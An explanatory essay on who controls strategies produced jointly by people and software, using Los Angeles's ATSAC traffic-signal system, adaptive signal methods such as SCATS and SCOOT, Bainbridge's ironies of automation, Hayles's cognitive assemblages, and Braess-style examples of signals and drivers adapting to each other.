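# Human control of strategies that people and machines produce together

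## What it means to control a strategy that people and machines make together

Researchers who study human control of automation examine how far people can direct, understand and correct the decisions that machines make or help to make. Their standard models involve one person and one machine, such as a pilot and an autopilot. But many automated decisions come from several groups of people and one or more programs, all of which change what they do in response to one another. In these cases, it is hard to say what control would mean or who could have it.

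A single road junction with traffic signals shows the difficulty. Software sets the length of each green light using data on passing cars from sensors in the road. Engineers choose the software's goal and how far it may vary the timings. Operators in a control room can impose a different timing when a crash blocks a lane. Drivers learn which junctions are slow and take other streets, which changes the traffic the sensors detect the following week. A blog post, mammoth's *jam hack* (2010), reproduces a description of the arrangement in Los Angeles, in which wire loops under the road trigger software in a box linked to the signals and also send data to a control centre, where engineers adjust timings remotely and a mouse click can stop or start the traffic. Suppose the eastbound green lasts forty seconds at half past eight. Nobody chose that figure; the software calculated it, and the result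 would have been different if the engineers had set a different limit or if a few hundred drivers had not stopped using the parallel street.

The junction and its four parties form a joint system, a group of people and software whose decisions together produce an outcome, each adjusting to what the others do. A pocket calculator and its owner preparing a tax return are not a joint system, because the calculator works by the same rules whatever its owner makes of the result. Over time a joint system produces an adaptive strategy, meaning a pattern of decisions that changes with experience or conditions, whether or not anyone designed it. The pattern of signal timings at the junction favours some streets over others, and people could arrange it differently, so it makes sense to ask who controls it, even though "strategy" usually implies a strategist and may seem too grand a word for signal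 timings.

Control covers at least three things: the decision itself, the understanding of why it came out as it did, and the power to change it. A police officer directing traffic by hand has all three, since he decides which street goes next, knows why, and can change his mind. Cabinet's *Blocking All Lanes* describes some early steps away from this. In New York and Detroit, officers in a series of traffic towers synchronized with one another to keep cars flowing in one direction, and in 1922 Houston built the same logic into a string of interconnected signals, which made the officer practically unnecessary. At a modern junction the software makes the decision. An off-duty engineer may understand why, the explanation may be in a log that nobody has read, or nobody may know. An operator can change the timing without knowing why the software chose it, and a resident can work out exactly why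 her street gets long reds without having any power to shorten them.

### Three accounts of where control lies

Three bodies of work describe systems of this kind, and they disagree about control. The oldest is distributed cognition, which the anthropologist Edwin Hutchins set out in *Cognition in the Wild* (1995) after long field studies of navigation aboard the USS Palau, a US Navy ship. Hutchins argued that cognition, which he treats as a kind of computation, is spread across people, their instruments and their surroundings, and across time, so that work in one place or at one hour shapes work in another. According to *Designing human-AI systems for complex settings* (2023), an article in *Ergonomics* that compares several such theories, the navigation took the coordinated work of ten people, none of whom individually determined the ship's progress.

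Erik Hollnagel and David Woods, whose main statement dates from 2005, care less about how the parts communicate. They call something a cognitive system if it can use experience to change its behaviour to achieve "anti-entropic" ends, which roughly means keeping order against a drift towards disorder. A person or a machine can qualify, and the two working together make a joint cognitive system. In their view, the analyst should treat the two as one unit and ask how it reaches its goals and stays in control when conditions change. The junction fits this account a little awkwardly, because Hollnagel and Woods's unit has goals, whereas drivers and traffic engineers may want quite different things. A joint system in the plainer sense needs no common goal.

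N. Katherine Hayles, a literary scholar, works on a larger scale. In *Literary Texts as Cognitive Assemblages* (2019), she objects that earlier research, including Hutchins's, tended to look at one person or at most a few people with a computer, and left out the infrastructure that now runs on computation, such as power grids and airport control. Hutchins's ten navigators are more than a few people, but her point about scale still holds. She uses the term "cognitive assemblage" for a changing collection of people and technical devices through which information and decisions flow. In *Cognitive Assemblages* (2016), she treats cognition as what the parts have in common and how they connect, and requires only that something use information to make choices within a context. *Unthought* (2017) defines cognition as "the process of interpreting information in contexts that connect it with meaning",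 which includes what plants and simple programs do.

An assemblage can gain and lose members, but it has a definite structure. In the book's first chapter, *Nonconscious Cognitions*, Hayles argues that sensors, actuators and the members' own cognitive processes precisely structure how they interact. One of her examples, from an interview for Emerj's *How Unconsciousness and Technology Shape Our Chaotic Worlds*, is the Los Angeles traffic signals, where the channels of communication stay exact as drivers come and go.

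The three accounts differ about control partly because they mean different things by it. Hutchins's claim is about who did the computing. Ten people and their charts can together produce a ship's course while one officer keeps the authority to order a turn. For Hollnagel and Woods, control is something the whole system has over its situation. That leaves open whether the people in the system control the machine, and treating both as one unit makes that question harder to ask. A city's signals might control the traffic well, in Hollnagel and Woods's sense, while no one in the city could explain the timings or get them changed before the evening.

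Hayles goes furthest, because in her account control moves around. Her 2019 essay on literary texts asks where "the nexus of control" lies and who, or what, is in control at different points. In an interview for Damiani's *When We Became Posthuman* (2025), she called it a disastrous mistake to think that human agency is the only agency at work in an assemblage, and she doubted that free will clearly operates there. In *Bacteria to AI* (2025), she wants people to rethink their basic assumptions about agency, decision-making and control.

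Hayles does not hand control to the machines, however. In *Can Computers Create Meanings?*, Hayles (2019) grants that computers are clearly not autonomous and argues that they evolve through partnership with people. *Bacteria to AI*, in a passage that Larsen (2026) quotes in a review of the book, even casts humans as guardians responsible for the welfare of all cognitive beings, including technical ones. A guardian needs some power to change things, so the position is less radical than its vocabulary suggests. It is also unfinished, since *Ethics for cognitive assemblages* (Hayles, 2022) finds alarmingly few ethical frameworks that suit such systems and lists how to account for responsibility when an algorithm is involved among the issues to work out.

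Hayles discusses Nick Montfort's "Taroko Gorge", a program that makes an endless nature poem by slotting random words into set positions in a line. She observes that Montfort wrote the code but is not in control of the lines that scroll up the screen. He did, however, choose the vocabulary and the shape of the lines, and he could switch the program off. When another writer, Scott Rettberg, substituted his own vocabulary, the program began to produce lines about zombies and saxophonists. Rettberg changed all the lines without picking any of them. The example therefore supports Hayles's claim that nobody in particular makes the decisions, but it is evidence against extending that claim to every kind of control. People in such cases keep the ability to act on the process that makes the decisions, and that ability comes in several forms.

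### Tuning, overriding and stopping

Rettberg's substitution is an example of tuning, which means setting the aims, limits and parameters within which software decides. Tuning affects every later decision, but it is slow because somebody has to notice a pattern, work out which setting produces it, change the setting and wait to see the result. The wait can be long at a junction, where drivers also respond to the new timings.

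People can also use tuning to add something the machine lacks. *Designing human-AI systems for complex settings* describes a study by Roth and colleagues (2018) of military transport scheduling. The machine's schedules were usually obsolete because circumstances had changed, sometimes including the commander's priorities. Once planners could adjust the parameters and add their own options, they considered a wider range of solutions than they might have come up with alone.

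A person overrides a machine by replacing one of its decisions. An override takes seconds or minutes and does not change the strategy unless the software learns from it. An operator who overrides the same signal every morning is doing a poor job of tuning it by hand. Overriding also depends on whether a person can tell a bad decision from a good one while it still matters. *Designing human-AI systems for complex settings* cites cases in which Go and chess grandmasters could not judge in time whether a computer's move was ingenious or a mistake, and concludes that people may be unable to use a power to approve or veto.

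How often people override a machine depends on more than the quality of its decisions. In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) quotes a 1972 observation that operators let the computer do most of the work when loads were light and stepped in much more often when loads were heavy. She also knew of one automated plant where managers had to be present on the night shift, or the operators would switch the process to manual.

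Stopping a machine prevents it from making any more decisions. It can be the fastest of the three and requires the least understanding, but it helps only where the stopped state is safe. Bainbridge's counter-example is an aircraft in flight, which a person or a machine must keep stable. Switching off a city's traffic signals leaves cars in the junctions. Bainbridge says a person can handle the shutdown if the process can run for several minutes while the operator works out what is happening. If it can fail within a few seconds, as a pressurised-water nuclear reactor can, the response must be automatic. If engineers cannot make that response reliable and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she thinks they should not build the process.

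### Why the person in reserve loses the skill to step in

Overriding and emergency stopping both assume that a capable person is standing by. Bainbridge, whose paper remains the standard reference on the subject, explains why automation itself makes that assumption unsafe. Her examples come mostly from process plants, with some from the flight deck. The designer regards the operator as unreliable and automates as much of the job as possible. The operator is left with the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate, and must also watch the machine and take over when it goes wrong. Bainbridge calls this an irony, by which she means a combination of circumstances whose result is the direct opposite of what one might expect.

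Taking over requires practice, which the operator no longer gets. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level smoothly and with few actions, while a novice makes it swing above and below the target. This skill fades with disuse, so an expert who has spent years monitoring may handle the plant like a novice when something is already wrong and the job calls for more skill than usual. Operators also lose their knowledge of how the plant behaves, because people recall best what they use often. They gain that knowledge in the first place by acting and seeing what happens.

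A person who takes over a process also needs to know its current state. Operators who ran plants by hand sometimes arrived fifteen to thirty minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing, but a person who must take over at once doesn't have that time. Bainbridge suspected that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which nobody could expect later generations of operators to have.

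Watching the machine is no easier. Bainbridge cites vigilance experiments in which even highly motivated people could keep effective visual attention for only about half an hour on a source where very little happens. Automation complacency, the tendency to check a machine less as it proves reliable, is a separate problem that affects even rested operators. Bainbridge doesn't use the term, but she says that operators will not monitor automatic equipment effectively once it has worked acceptably for a long period. This is hard to call irrational, because each check that finds nothing takes time and has no visible benefit. If the machine fails once in ten thousand cycles, most people will have stopped looking well before the failure. Requiring a written log does not help much, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. In her view, artificially raising the failure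 rate to keep operators alert would be a mistake, because they would stop trusting the system.

Even an attentive monitor, she argues, has an impossible task. If the computer does the job because it can weigh more factors, faster, than a person can, no person can check in real time that it is following its rules correctly. The monitor can only judge whether the results look acceptable, which requires the same human judgment that the designers thought inadequate when they installed the computer.

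Bainbridge suggests that operators could run the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on simulators. Where a person must follow the machine's decisions in detail, the computer should make them by methods and at a rate that the person can follow, even if other methods would be technically more efficient. She acknowledges that no simulator can include a fault that nobody has foreseen. Written procedures cannot cover every possibility either, so plants that train operators to follow instructions still depend on them to think for themselves when the instructions don't apply. Her final irony is that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the greatest investment in training. *The ironies of 'human factors'* (Hollnagel and Dekker, 2024) treats an irony as a solution that makes the problem worse, and applies the idea to the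 human factors discipline's reliance on training, procedures and design as well as on automation.

The 1983 paper provides modest evidence. Its five-page argument draws on a few experiments and some plant experience, and it does not measure how much skill people lose or how quickly. Later research points the same way. *Designing human-AI systems for complex settings* reports that, in studies, people who supervise automation tend to have difficulty detecting that something has gone wrong and understanding what it is, which makes it hard for them to intervene effectively. The direction of the effect seems well established, but its size would need to be measured in each workplace.

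Joint systems add two complications that Bainbridge's plant did not have. Her operator could compare the process with target values on a display, but an adaptive strategy has no fixed target, since last year's pattern may be wrong for this year's traffic. She also warned that automatic control can hide a failure by compensating for it until the trend is beyond control. In a joint system, people may also hide failures this way without meaning to. If drivers avoid a badly timed junction, its queues stay short and operators in the control room see no problem.

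### Four questions to ask of any joint system

Four narrower questions about who controls a joint system are easier to check than whether "people" control it, which is too broad a question to have a useful answer. The answer may be a different party for each of the four.

- **Who sets the aims?** Someone decides that a signal should reduce average delay, say, and not the longest wait on a side street. The decision may have come with the software as a default, in which case the people who run the system may not know that anyone made it.
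- **Who picks the actions?** What counts is the ordinary case, when nobody steps in. A person who confirms every proposal picks the actions only if he can recognise a bad proposal and sometimes refuses one.
- **Who can explain the strategy?** An explanation of one decision is not enough. A log may show that a green light ran long because eleven cars were waiting, and still leave it a mystery why the whole district favours through traffic. The standard of meaningful human control depends heavily on there being a person who can answer this.
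- **Who can change it in time?** The harm sets the deadline. A collision allows seconds, and a jam after a crash allows some minutes, enough for an override by somebody who has kept in practice. A slow shift of traffic onto residential streets allows months for tuning, provided that someone notices it.

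## City traffic signals: what the software decides and what people decide

Los Angeles controls its traffic signals from a single centre, using a system called ATSAC. Engineers at the city's Department of Transportation (LADOT) built the first version for the 1984 Olympics, to move traffic around the Coliseum, the main stadium. The name first stood for Automated Traffic Surveillance and Control and now stands for Advanced Transportation System and Coordination. According to LADOT, the system managed 118 signals in 1984 and 4,850 when the city opened a new control centre under Mayor Eric Garcetti, who left office in December 2022. Xu (2025), in *Signals, Sensors, and Smart Streets*, reported nearly 5,000 after a student visit to the centre in October 2025. LADOT's fact sheet, *Advanced Transportation System and Coordination (ATSAC)*, also lists more than 26,000 vehicle detectors and 7,500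 miles of streets.

### From a wire in the road to a changed light

The wire loops under the road carry a small alternating current. A car's metal body changes a loop's inductance, which lets equipment in a roadside cabinet detect the vehicle. The equipment can also count vehicles and time how long each one covers the loop, which gives a rough idea of how crowded the lane is. The cabinet sends these readings to the control centre, where software estimates the demand from each direction, calculates new timings and sends them back. A controller in the cabinet then changes the lights.

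The controller does not carry out every instruction it receives. It enforces a minimum length for each green and leaves pedestrians enough time to finish crossing. In American signal cabinets, a separate device switches the junction to flashing lights if it detects greens in two conflicting directions. Neither the software nor an operator can therefore make the worst mistakes, such as sending both streets through at once.

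Within that range, a timing consists of three quantities. The first is the cycle, the time a signal takes to serve every direction once. Each change of direction wastes a few seconds while the junction clears and the next drivers start moving. If these changes waste ten seconds per cycle, that is a sixth of a 60-second cycle but only a twelfth of a 120-second one. Longer cycles therefore move more cars, but a pedestrian who has just missed the walk signal waits longer.

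The green split is the share of the cycle given to each direction of traffic. The offset is the delay between the start of green at one junction and the start of green at the next. If two junctions are 400 metres apart and cars travel at 50 kilometres an hour, the drive takes about 29 seconds. An offset of 29 seconds therefore lets eastbound cars that leave the first junction at the start of green reach the second just as its light turns green. But if both signals have a 90-second cycle and a 45-second green, westbound cars that leave the second junction at the start of green reach the first 13 seconds after its green has ended, and wait 32 seconds. A single offset can suit both directions only at certain combinations of distance, speed and cycle length, so for most pairs of junctions it has to favour one direction. Choosing which direction to favour means deciding whose time matters more,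 although the offset looks like a technical setting.

Engineers also choose how much a signal may respond to traffic. Xu lists the modes that a LADOT engineer explained to the students. A pre-timed signal follows a schedule. A semi-actuated signal usually stays green for the main road until a detector registers someone on the side street. A fully actuated signal uses detectors on every approach to start and end each green. In adaptive mode, a group of signals adjusts its timings together as traffic changes.

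### A library of plans or a series of small adjustments

The two best-known adaptive systems date from the 1970s and adapt in different ways. Engineers at the New South Wales roads authority developed one of them, SCATS (the Sydney Coordinated Adaptive Traffic System). In its classic form, SCATS selects green splits and offsets from a library of plans that engineers wrote in advance, but it adjusts the cycle length in small steps.

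SCATS bases the choice on the degree of saturation, which is the share of green time that traffic used. Suppose a green light lasts 40 seconds, and the detector at the stop line is uncovered for 24 of them, spread over 15 gaps between vehicles. In dense traffic those 15 gaps would take 1.2 seconds each, or 18 seconds in total. The other six seconds were unused, so traffic used 34 of the 40 seconds and the degree of saturation is 0.85.

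The software then calculates how saturated each direction would be under each stored plan, given the same traffic. Suppose the current plan divides the green time equally, and saturation is 0.95 for north-south traffic and 0.60 for east-west. A 60/40 plan would give 0.79 and 0.75, and a 70/30 plan would give 0.68 and 1.00. SCATS selects the 60/40 plan because its highest saturation is lower than that of the other two. If the best division were 55/45 and nobody had put that in the library, the classic version could not use it.

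Britain's Transport and Road Research Laboratory developed SCOOT, the Split Cycle Offset Optimisation Technique, with signal manufacturers. Its detectors usually lie well upstream of the stop line, so the software can model the queue there before it forms. A few seconds before each change of lights, the software compares changing on time with changing up to four seconds earlier or later. Only about one second of any shift carries over into the next cycle. SCOOT can also adjust the offset once a cycle and the cycle length every few minutes, again in small steps.

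Because of this difference, engineers can know more in advance about SCATS timings than about SCOOT timings. An engineer can print out a SCATS library and read every split that the junction might use. With SCOOT, the engineer sets minimum and maximum greens and can give some streets more weight, and the timings drift between those limits. At one second per 90-second cycle, the split could move by as much as 40 seconds in an hour. Each step is simple to explain, but nobody approved the timing that a few hundred steps produce. Explaining that timing would mean reconstructing the traffic that led to it.

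LADOT developed its own system. One stated goal is "optimally allocating green time to different modes and in different directions", but the fact sheet does not name the quantity to be optimised. Minimising total delay for vehicles, total delay for people or the longest wait would give different timings at a junction where a full bus crosses a road of single-occupant cars.

### Who decides what, from seconds to years

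| Timescale | Who decides | What they decide in Los Angeles | What limits them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds to minutes | Software | How long each green lasts, and whether a late train gets extra time | The engineers' settings and the controller's safety rules |
| Minutes to hours | Control-room operators | Timings for a crash, a street closure or a crowd leaving a stadium | What they can see, and the same safety rules |
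| Months | LADOT engineers, with the transit agency | Which signals use which mode, and which of them favour trains or buses | Street layout, equipment, money and the Council's directions |
| Years | The City Council | Which travellers the signals should favour | What engineers can and will put into practice |

The software handles late trains and buses within limits that people set. LADOT gives light rail and bus rapid transit a window of green that matches the timetable. If a train or bus is late, the system can extend its green, generally by up to 10% of the cycle, or 12 seconds in a 120-second cycle.

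Suppose the train's green normally runs from second 0 to second 60. A late train reaches the junction at second 68. Without an extension it would wait 52 seconds for the next cycle, so the software holds the green for another eight seconds. Another train arrives at second 75 and would need a fifteen-second extension, which is over the limit, so it waits 45 seconds.

The extra time comes from the cross street. A lane lets through roughly one car every two seconds, so an eight-second extension leaves about four cars per lane waiting for another cycle. With four full lanes, 16 drivers each lose up to two minutes, or about 1,900 seconds in all. A hundred passengers on the train save 5,200 seconds between them, so the extension looks worthwhile. By the same arithmetic, the fifteen seconds that the second train needed would also have been worthwhile if the train was full, and even five seconds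 would have been too many for a train with ten passengers. A fixed cap is the same however many passengers are aboard, but it is simple and predictable, and it protects the cross street from a long run of late trains. The software decides whether a train is late and how much of the allowance it needs, but somebody set the size of the allowance by judging how much delay cross traffic should put up with.

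Operators deal with circumstances that the ordinary settings do not cover. LADOT programs special timings in advance for crowds at the Coliseum and Dodger Stadium. Other interventions come without notice, as when a security incident closed the streets around City Hall a few hours after the students' visit. Operators also have to work with the people who control neighbouring roads and tracks. The state transportation department, Caltrans, runs its own traffic management centre, which Cabinet described as a few blocks from the city's. The city's centre now occupies a floor of a Caltrans building.

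Xu learned that the city's cameras show live pictures but do not record them. That protects drivers' privacy, but nobody can replay what an operator saw before overriding a signal. A later review would have to rely on detector data and any notes the operator made.

### How a Council direction became a setting, and trains began to stop

The slower decisions are easiest to follow in *Dwell Recall, Transit Signal Priority, and Preemption* (Rubio-Cornejo, 2026), a report to the City Council by LADOT's general manager. The report describes what the department did after the Council told it in October 2024 to reduce signal delay for transit vehicles "to the greatest extent possible".

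In early August 2025, LADOT switched on one tool, dwell recall, along four rail and busway lines. On some streets, trains have their own "proceed" signal. A train used to trigger it by passing over a detector, often after slowing down, and a train that arrived late in the parallel street's green could miss the signal and wait a whole cycle. With dwell recall, the signal appears whenever the parallel street has a green and no conflicting movement needs the junction, whether or not a train is there.

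Metro, the county agency that runs the trains and buses, found that the setting helped in some places, including two stations on Exposition Boulevard. But on Marmion Way, trains that used to clear the signals were stopping at them. Metro told LADOT this in a letter of 21 November. By 19 February 2026, LADOT's list of junctions showed the setting as off at seven junctions on Marmion Way and at three others, each marked "No per Metro". Sixteen months passed between the Council's direction and the corrected list, including more than three between the setting being switched on and Metro's letter.

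This is a fairly reassuring example of tuning. Metro's staff noticed a bad result, they had someone to tell, and LADOT accepted the correction. But in its letter, Metro reports only what its staff observed, gives no counts of stops or travel times, and doesn't explain why trains began to stop. Correcting the strategy on Marmion Way without publishing an account of what had gone wrong is tolerable when the setting affects seven junctions and the people who suffer from it can see the effect from the front of a train.

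Copper wire theft also affected the settings. Metro says it has put many of the track detectors out of service. A train cannot request a green light through a disabled detector, so dwell recall became necessary to keep the A Line moving, although journeys took longer. The Council wanted this setting in order to speed trains up, but in those places it was already in use to compensate for the missing detectors.

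The Council directed that transit get priority to "the greatest extent possible" but did not define that extent. Taken literally, the phrase would mean full preemption everywhere, in which a train interrupts the normal signal cycle and crosses without slowing down. Rubio-Cornejo objects that full preemption is costly and may delay people on the crossing street, including cyclists, pedestrians and passengers on other buses. LADOT therefore assesses each junction separately. Full preemption puts the train ahead of everyone. Transit signal priority lets a bus or train request a longer or earlier green, which takes a limited amount of time from others. Dwell recall gives it green time that nobody else was competing for.

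Together, these settings in effect rank trains, buses, cars and pedestrians, but no single vote produced the ranking. The Council set a direction, and engineers worked out the ranking junction by junction. Rubio-Cornejo then recommended that the Council "note and file" the report, which would leave the ranking with the engineers. There is a good case for that, because councillors have no particular insight into the phasing at Flower Street and Adams Boulevard. However, it makes the aims harder for residents to find and dispute.

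Some of the aims are also old. The city's existing bus priority system uses loops in the road, and LADOT installed it mainly on streets served by Metro's Rapid bus lines, a programme of the early 2000s. Metro suspended most of those lines in 2020 and merged them into local routes. A replacement that uses satellite positioning should cover 280 signals by the end of 2026, under 6% of the city's total. Until the city extends it, the older system will still give buses priority mainly on the streets chosen for the Rapid lines twenty years ago.

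### Does distributed cognition mean distributed control?

Hayles has used ATSAC as an example of a cognitive assemblage for about a decade. She wrote in her 2016 article that assemblages build what they learn into "adaptive strategies", "evolving through experience to create new strategies and kinds of responses" (quoted in *N Katherine Hayles*, Hayward's account of one of her guest lectures). The summary of her interview with Emerj goes further and describes signals controlled by algorithms that "self evolve".

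Hayles's claim about cognition holds up well here. No person could read 26,000 detectors, and in *Unthought* she argues that people design technical cognition to keep human consciousness from being overwhelmed by information. The software registers queues that no operator has seen, but its detectors can't distinguish a police cordon that an operator knows about from any other jam. Metro's drivers knew about Marmion Way before the engineers did. The signal timings depend on all of this information, which no single person or system has.

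The description "self evolve" is more doubtful. LADOT describes software that monitors traffic volumes and adjusts the signal timings as they change. A rule that gives a longer green to a longer queue can produce different timings every day while the rule itself stays the same. People came up with the new kinds of response, such as showing trains a proceed signal before the trains request one. Hayles could reasonably reply that she is talking about the assemblage, which includes those people. The joint system does evolve through experience in that sense, but most of that evolution happens only as fast as agencies exchange letters.

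Control of traffic signals in Los Angeles is unequal and mostly runs in one direction, even if, as Hayles told Damiani, "agency is distributed, cognition is distributed". The Council can tell LADOT to favour trains, LADOT can set the allowance at 12 seconds, and the software can use up to that limit. The software cannot raise the limit or decide to give cyclists more attention. Thousands of drivers contribute data with every journey, but their only say in the aims is as voters. Hutchins's ship had a similar arrangement, with authority held by a few of the many people who contributed to the result.

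One objection is that the people who write the priorities may not control the result. The Council asked for faster trains, but for some months trains on one stretch stopped more often. Thieves with no authority over the signals changed how the signals treated trains. Drivers can also undo part of a retiming by changing their routes. These cases show that a few people can control the aims while losing some control over the outcomes, and to that extent Hayles is right that human intentions don't settle what happens. The cases are weaker evidence that the software has control, since on Marmion Way it did what its settings required, and the people who chose those settings had misjudged their effect.

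Hayles's own account allows for this distinction. The British Society for Literature and Science's review, *Hayles, N. Katherine, Unthought* (2018), quotes her as calling cognitive assemblages "inherently political" because they negotiate between different powers and stakeholders. For traffic signals to be political, there must be someone to lobby, and in Los Angeles, Metro knew whom to write to.

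### What other cities have installed, and who measured it

Most of the evidence that adaptive signals reduce delay comes from the organisations that run them. For Los Angeles, LADOT relies on a 2013 study by the Texas A&M Transportation Institute. LADOT's fact sheet gives a general estimate that corridors with synchronised signals "would produce" 13% higher speeds and 32% to 43% less delay. Its announcement of the new control centre attributes a reduction of more than 32% in stopped delay on main streets to ATSAC itself. Neither document separates the benefit of adapting to live traffic from the benefit of good offsets, which a city can get from a fixed schedule.

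More recent figures come from Tees Valley, in north-east England. Inc. Russia reported in 2026 that, according to the area's combined authority, a system costing over £2 million had cut delays at six congested junctions by a total of 5,000 hours in twelve months and halved waiting times at some spots. The software maintains a live model of the road network, covering 196 sets of signals, and changes timings without an operator when it predicts a jam.

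More than half of the saving, 2,780 hours, came from a single large junction. That is about 7.6 hours a day, or an average of 1.4 seconds per vehicle if we guess that 20,000 vehicles use the junction daily. The saving could still be worth having, since most of it probably goes to a minority of drivers at rush hour, and small savings across many vehicles also reduce fuel use. But the headline figure makes the effect on a typical journey seem larger than it is, and it covers only six junctions in a much larger network. Delay at other junctions may have risen, or it may have fallen too, so an independent count of the whole network would be much more informative.

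Caltrans and the Transportation Agency for Monterey County switched nine signals along about nine miles of California's Highway 68 to adaptive control on 4 May 2026, in a five-year pilot that has no results yet. According to OKDIARIO's *California rolled out its first AI-driven highway traffic management system* (2026), the county agency authorised up to $1.2 million for the equipment, whereas rebuilding the junctions could cost upwards of $200 million. Given that difference, the signals could be a sensible purchase even if they helped only a little. The article also cites the Federal Highway Administration as saying that many studies have found improvements of 10% or more, and that fewer than 1% of American signals use adaptive control. Traffic on Highway 68 varies with tourist seasons, race weekends and diversions from Highway 101. An adaptive system should do best in these conditions,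 but they also make a before-and-after comparison hardest to do properly. Caltrans says the project team will report to the county agency's board, so here too the owners will assess their own system.

The least flattering evidence comes from a newspaper report on Gurugram, a city near Delhi. The Gurugram Metropolitan Development Authority is fitting 111 junctions with adaptive signals for 125 million rupees, and its officials say that all of the signals work. In September 2026, *Gurugram smart signals struggle in rush hours, cops switch to manual mode*, in the Hindustan Times, described a week of checks at several junctions. The reporter found that signals on some major roads were often controlled manually, especially in the evenings. An assistant police commissioner confirmed that officers regularly switch off the automatic timers and follow "no specific protocols" when they do.

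Limits of the equipment may explain why officers intervene. A GMDA official, Manoj Saini, said the cameras detect movement within 20 to 30 metres, or about five cars in a lane. Officers said they intervene to prevent queues a kilometre long. At that range, a camera records much the same image whether a queue is short or very long, so software that relies on it has little information when traffic is worst. Officers also blamed sudden lane changes and motorcycles squeezing through gaps. Saini acknowledged that heavy dust can blur the cameras and that periodic breakdowns stop them from detecting traffic.

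The reporting shows that the software picks the actions in the quiet afternoon and the police often pick them at rush hour. This resembles a pattern Bainbridge quoted from 1972, in which operators stepped in more when loads were heavy. The reporting doesn't show that the officers do better, and nobody appears to have compared queues under manual and automatic control. When more cars arrive than a junction can handle, no signal timing will clear them, and an officer who empties one approach may be filling the next junction with cars.

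Authority is also more divided in Gurugram than in Los Angeles. GMDA owns the system and sets its aim, which Saini described as "zero manual intervention", but every evening the police decide, junction by junction, not to follow it. Saini said the two bodies are working together to reach the goal. Better detection might leave officers with little reason to intervene. Forbidding them to intervene would also meet the goal, but it wouldn't shorten the queues. To choose between these options, GMDA's engineers would need to know where and when officers take over, and what they do that the software doesn't. GMDA keeps no separate record of minor breakdowns or maintenance calls, and neither it nor the police gave the newspaper a count of overrides.

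## Signals and drivers that adapt to each other

Better records of overrides would show Gurugram's engineers when the police step in, but not how drivers respond to the timings. A retiming that cuts delay for current traffic can increase it once drivers change their routes. Mathematicians have studied this feedback loop since the 1970s, mostly on networks small enough to work out by hand. In several of their examples, a joint strategy gets steadily worse even though each step looks like an improvement to the person or program taking it.

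### A new road that slows everyone down

Dietrich Braess published the best-known example, which has no signals, in 1968. *Intelligent Control of Urban Road Networks* (Smith, 2009) uses it to introduce the problem of signal control. Six units of traffic travel from an origin to a destination by two routes. Each route has a narrow link and a wide link, and the narrow link comes first on one route and last on the other. If we treat the model's units as minutes, a narrow link takes each driver ten times the flow on it, and a wide link takes 50 plus the flow.

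With three units on each route, every driver spends 30 minutes on a narrow link and 53 on a wide one, or 83 in total. This is a route equilibrium, a distribution of traffic in which no driver can switch to a quicker route. Traffic engineers call it Wardrop's condition, after the researcher who stated it in 1952.

Now the city builds a short link that lets drivers use both narrow links and skip both wide ones. The new link takes 10 minutes plus one minute for each unit of traffic on it. The first driver to try it spends about 30 + 10 + 30 = 70 minutes and saves 13. Others follow, but each adds traffic to both narrow links and slows everyone else down. Drivers stop switching when each of the three routes carries two units. The narrow links then carry four units and take 40 minutes, so an old route takes 40 + 52 = 92 minutes and the new one takes 40 + 12 + 40 = 92. Every driver's trip is nine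 minutes longer than before the link was built, and no driver can recover that time by returning to an old route alone.

Smith then treats the fixed part of the new link's travel time as something an engineer could adjust. Cutting it from 10 minutes to zero lengthens everyone's journey to about 99 minutes. If it is raised to 23 minutes, nobody uses the link and journeys return to 83 minutes.

If the travel time on each link of a network rises linearly with its flow, the average travel time at a route equilibrium is at most a third higher than the lowest possible average. In Braess's network it is 11% higher. Signals can do much more harm, because they change the capacity of the roads as well as the traffic on them.

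### A signal that cuts delay and loses capacity

In Smith's signal example, two routes connect the same origin and destination and meet at one junction, where the signal gives green to one route at a time. Route 2 is longer but twice as wide at the junction. Suppose a permanent green would let through 1,000 vehicles an hour from route 1 or 2,000 from route 2, rates that engineers call saturation flows. If the signal divides the green time equally, the junction can pass 500 + 1,000 = 1,500 vehicles an hour.

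Suppose the drivers have reached a route equilibrium with more of them on route 1. Route 1 is shorter, so the two journeys can take equally long only if drivers on route 1 wait longer at the signal. Because route 1 has more cars and each waits longer, an engineer or program trying to cut total delay will move some green time from route 2 to route 1. This reduces total delay for the traffic on the road that day. But route 1 is now quicker, so a few drivers switch to it. They lengthen its queue, and the engineer or program has the same reason as before to give route 1 more green time.

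Each tenth of the green time that moves from route 2 to route 1 cuts route 2's capacity by 200 vehicles an hour and raises route 1's by 100. The junction can pass 1,400 vehicles an hour when route 1 has 60% of the green and 1,200 when it has 80%. The loop ends with all the green and all the drivers on route 1, which can carry 1,000 vehicles an hour, while route 2 could have carried 2,000 with all the green. If 1,200 drivers an hour want to travel, the queues start to grow without limit well before the loop ends.

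Thirty years earlier, Smith (1979) had shown in *Traffic control and route-choice; a simple example* that Webster's method, a standard way to set signals from observed flows, could severely reduce a network's capacity. The argument hardly depends on how fast drivers switch routes or the signal responds, as long as both keep moving in these directions.

The textbook *Transportation Network Analysis, Volume I* (Boyles, Lownes and Unnikrishnan, 2025) gives a numerical example. An engineer repeatedly retimes a signal so that both approaches use the same share of their green time, which is close to what SCATS is designed to do. Between retimings, drivers switch approaches until both have the same delay.

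| Retimings so far | Green for approach 1 (seconds) | Green for approach 2 (seconds) | Delay for each driver (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 48 | 12 | 2.11 |
| 1 | 48.3 | 11.7 | 2.26 |
| 5 | 49.1 | 10.9 | 3.12 |
| 10 | 49.5 | 10.5 | 5.11 |
| 20 | 49.88 | 10.12 | 16.58 |
| 50 | 49.998 | 10.002 | 855.92 |

Fifty retimings move just under two seconds of green time. That is enough because the junction starts with almost no spare capacity. The flows in the example imply that approach 2 is twice as wide as approach 1, and that the junction's capacity falls from 36 vehicles a minute to 35, which equals demand. Real drivers would take another route or stay at home rather than wait fourteen hours, but the model does not allow this. The early rows are more realistic and perhaps more worrying, because the first retiming adds only nine seconds to each driver's delay, which few people would notice.

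### Making the narrow road wait longer

Smith's remedy is a rule he calls P0, which sets the green times so that s1d1 = s2d2. Here s1 and s2 are the saturation flows of the two routes at the junction, and d1 and d2 are the delays per vehicle there. Since s2 is twice s1 in the example, d1 must be twice d2, so by design each driver on the narrow route waits twice as long at the signal as each driver on the wide one.

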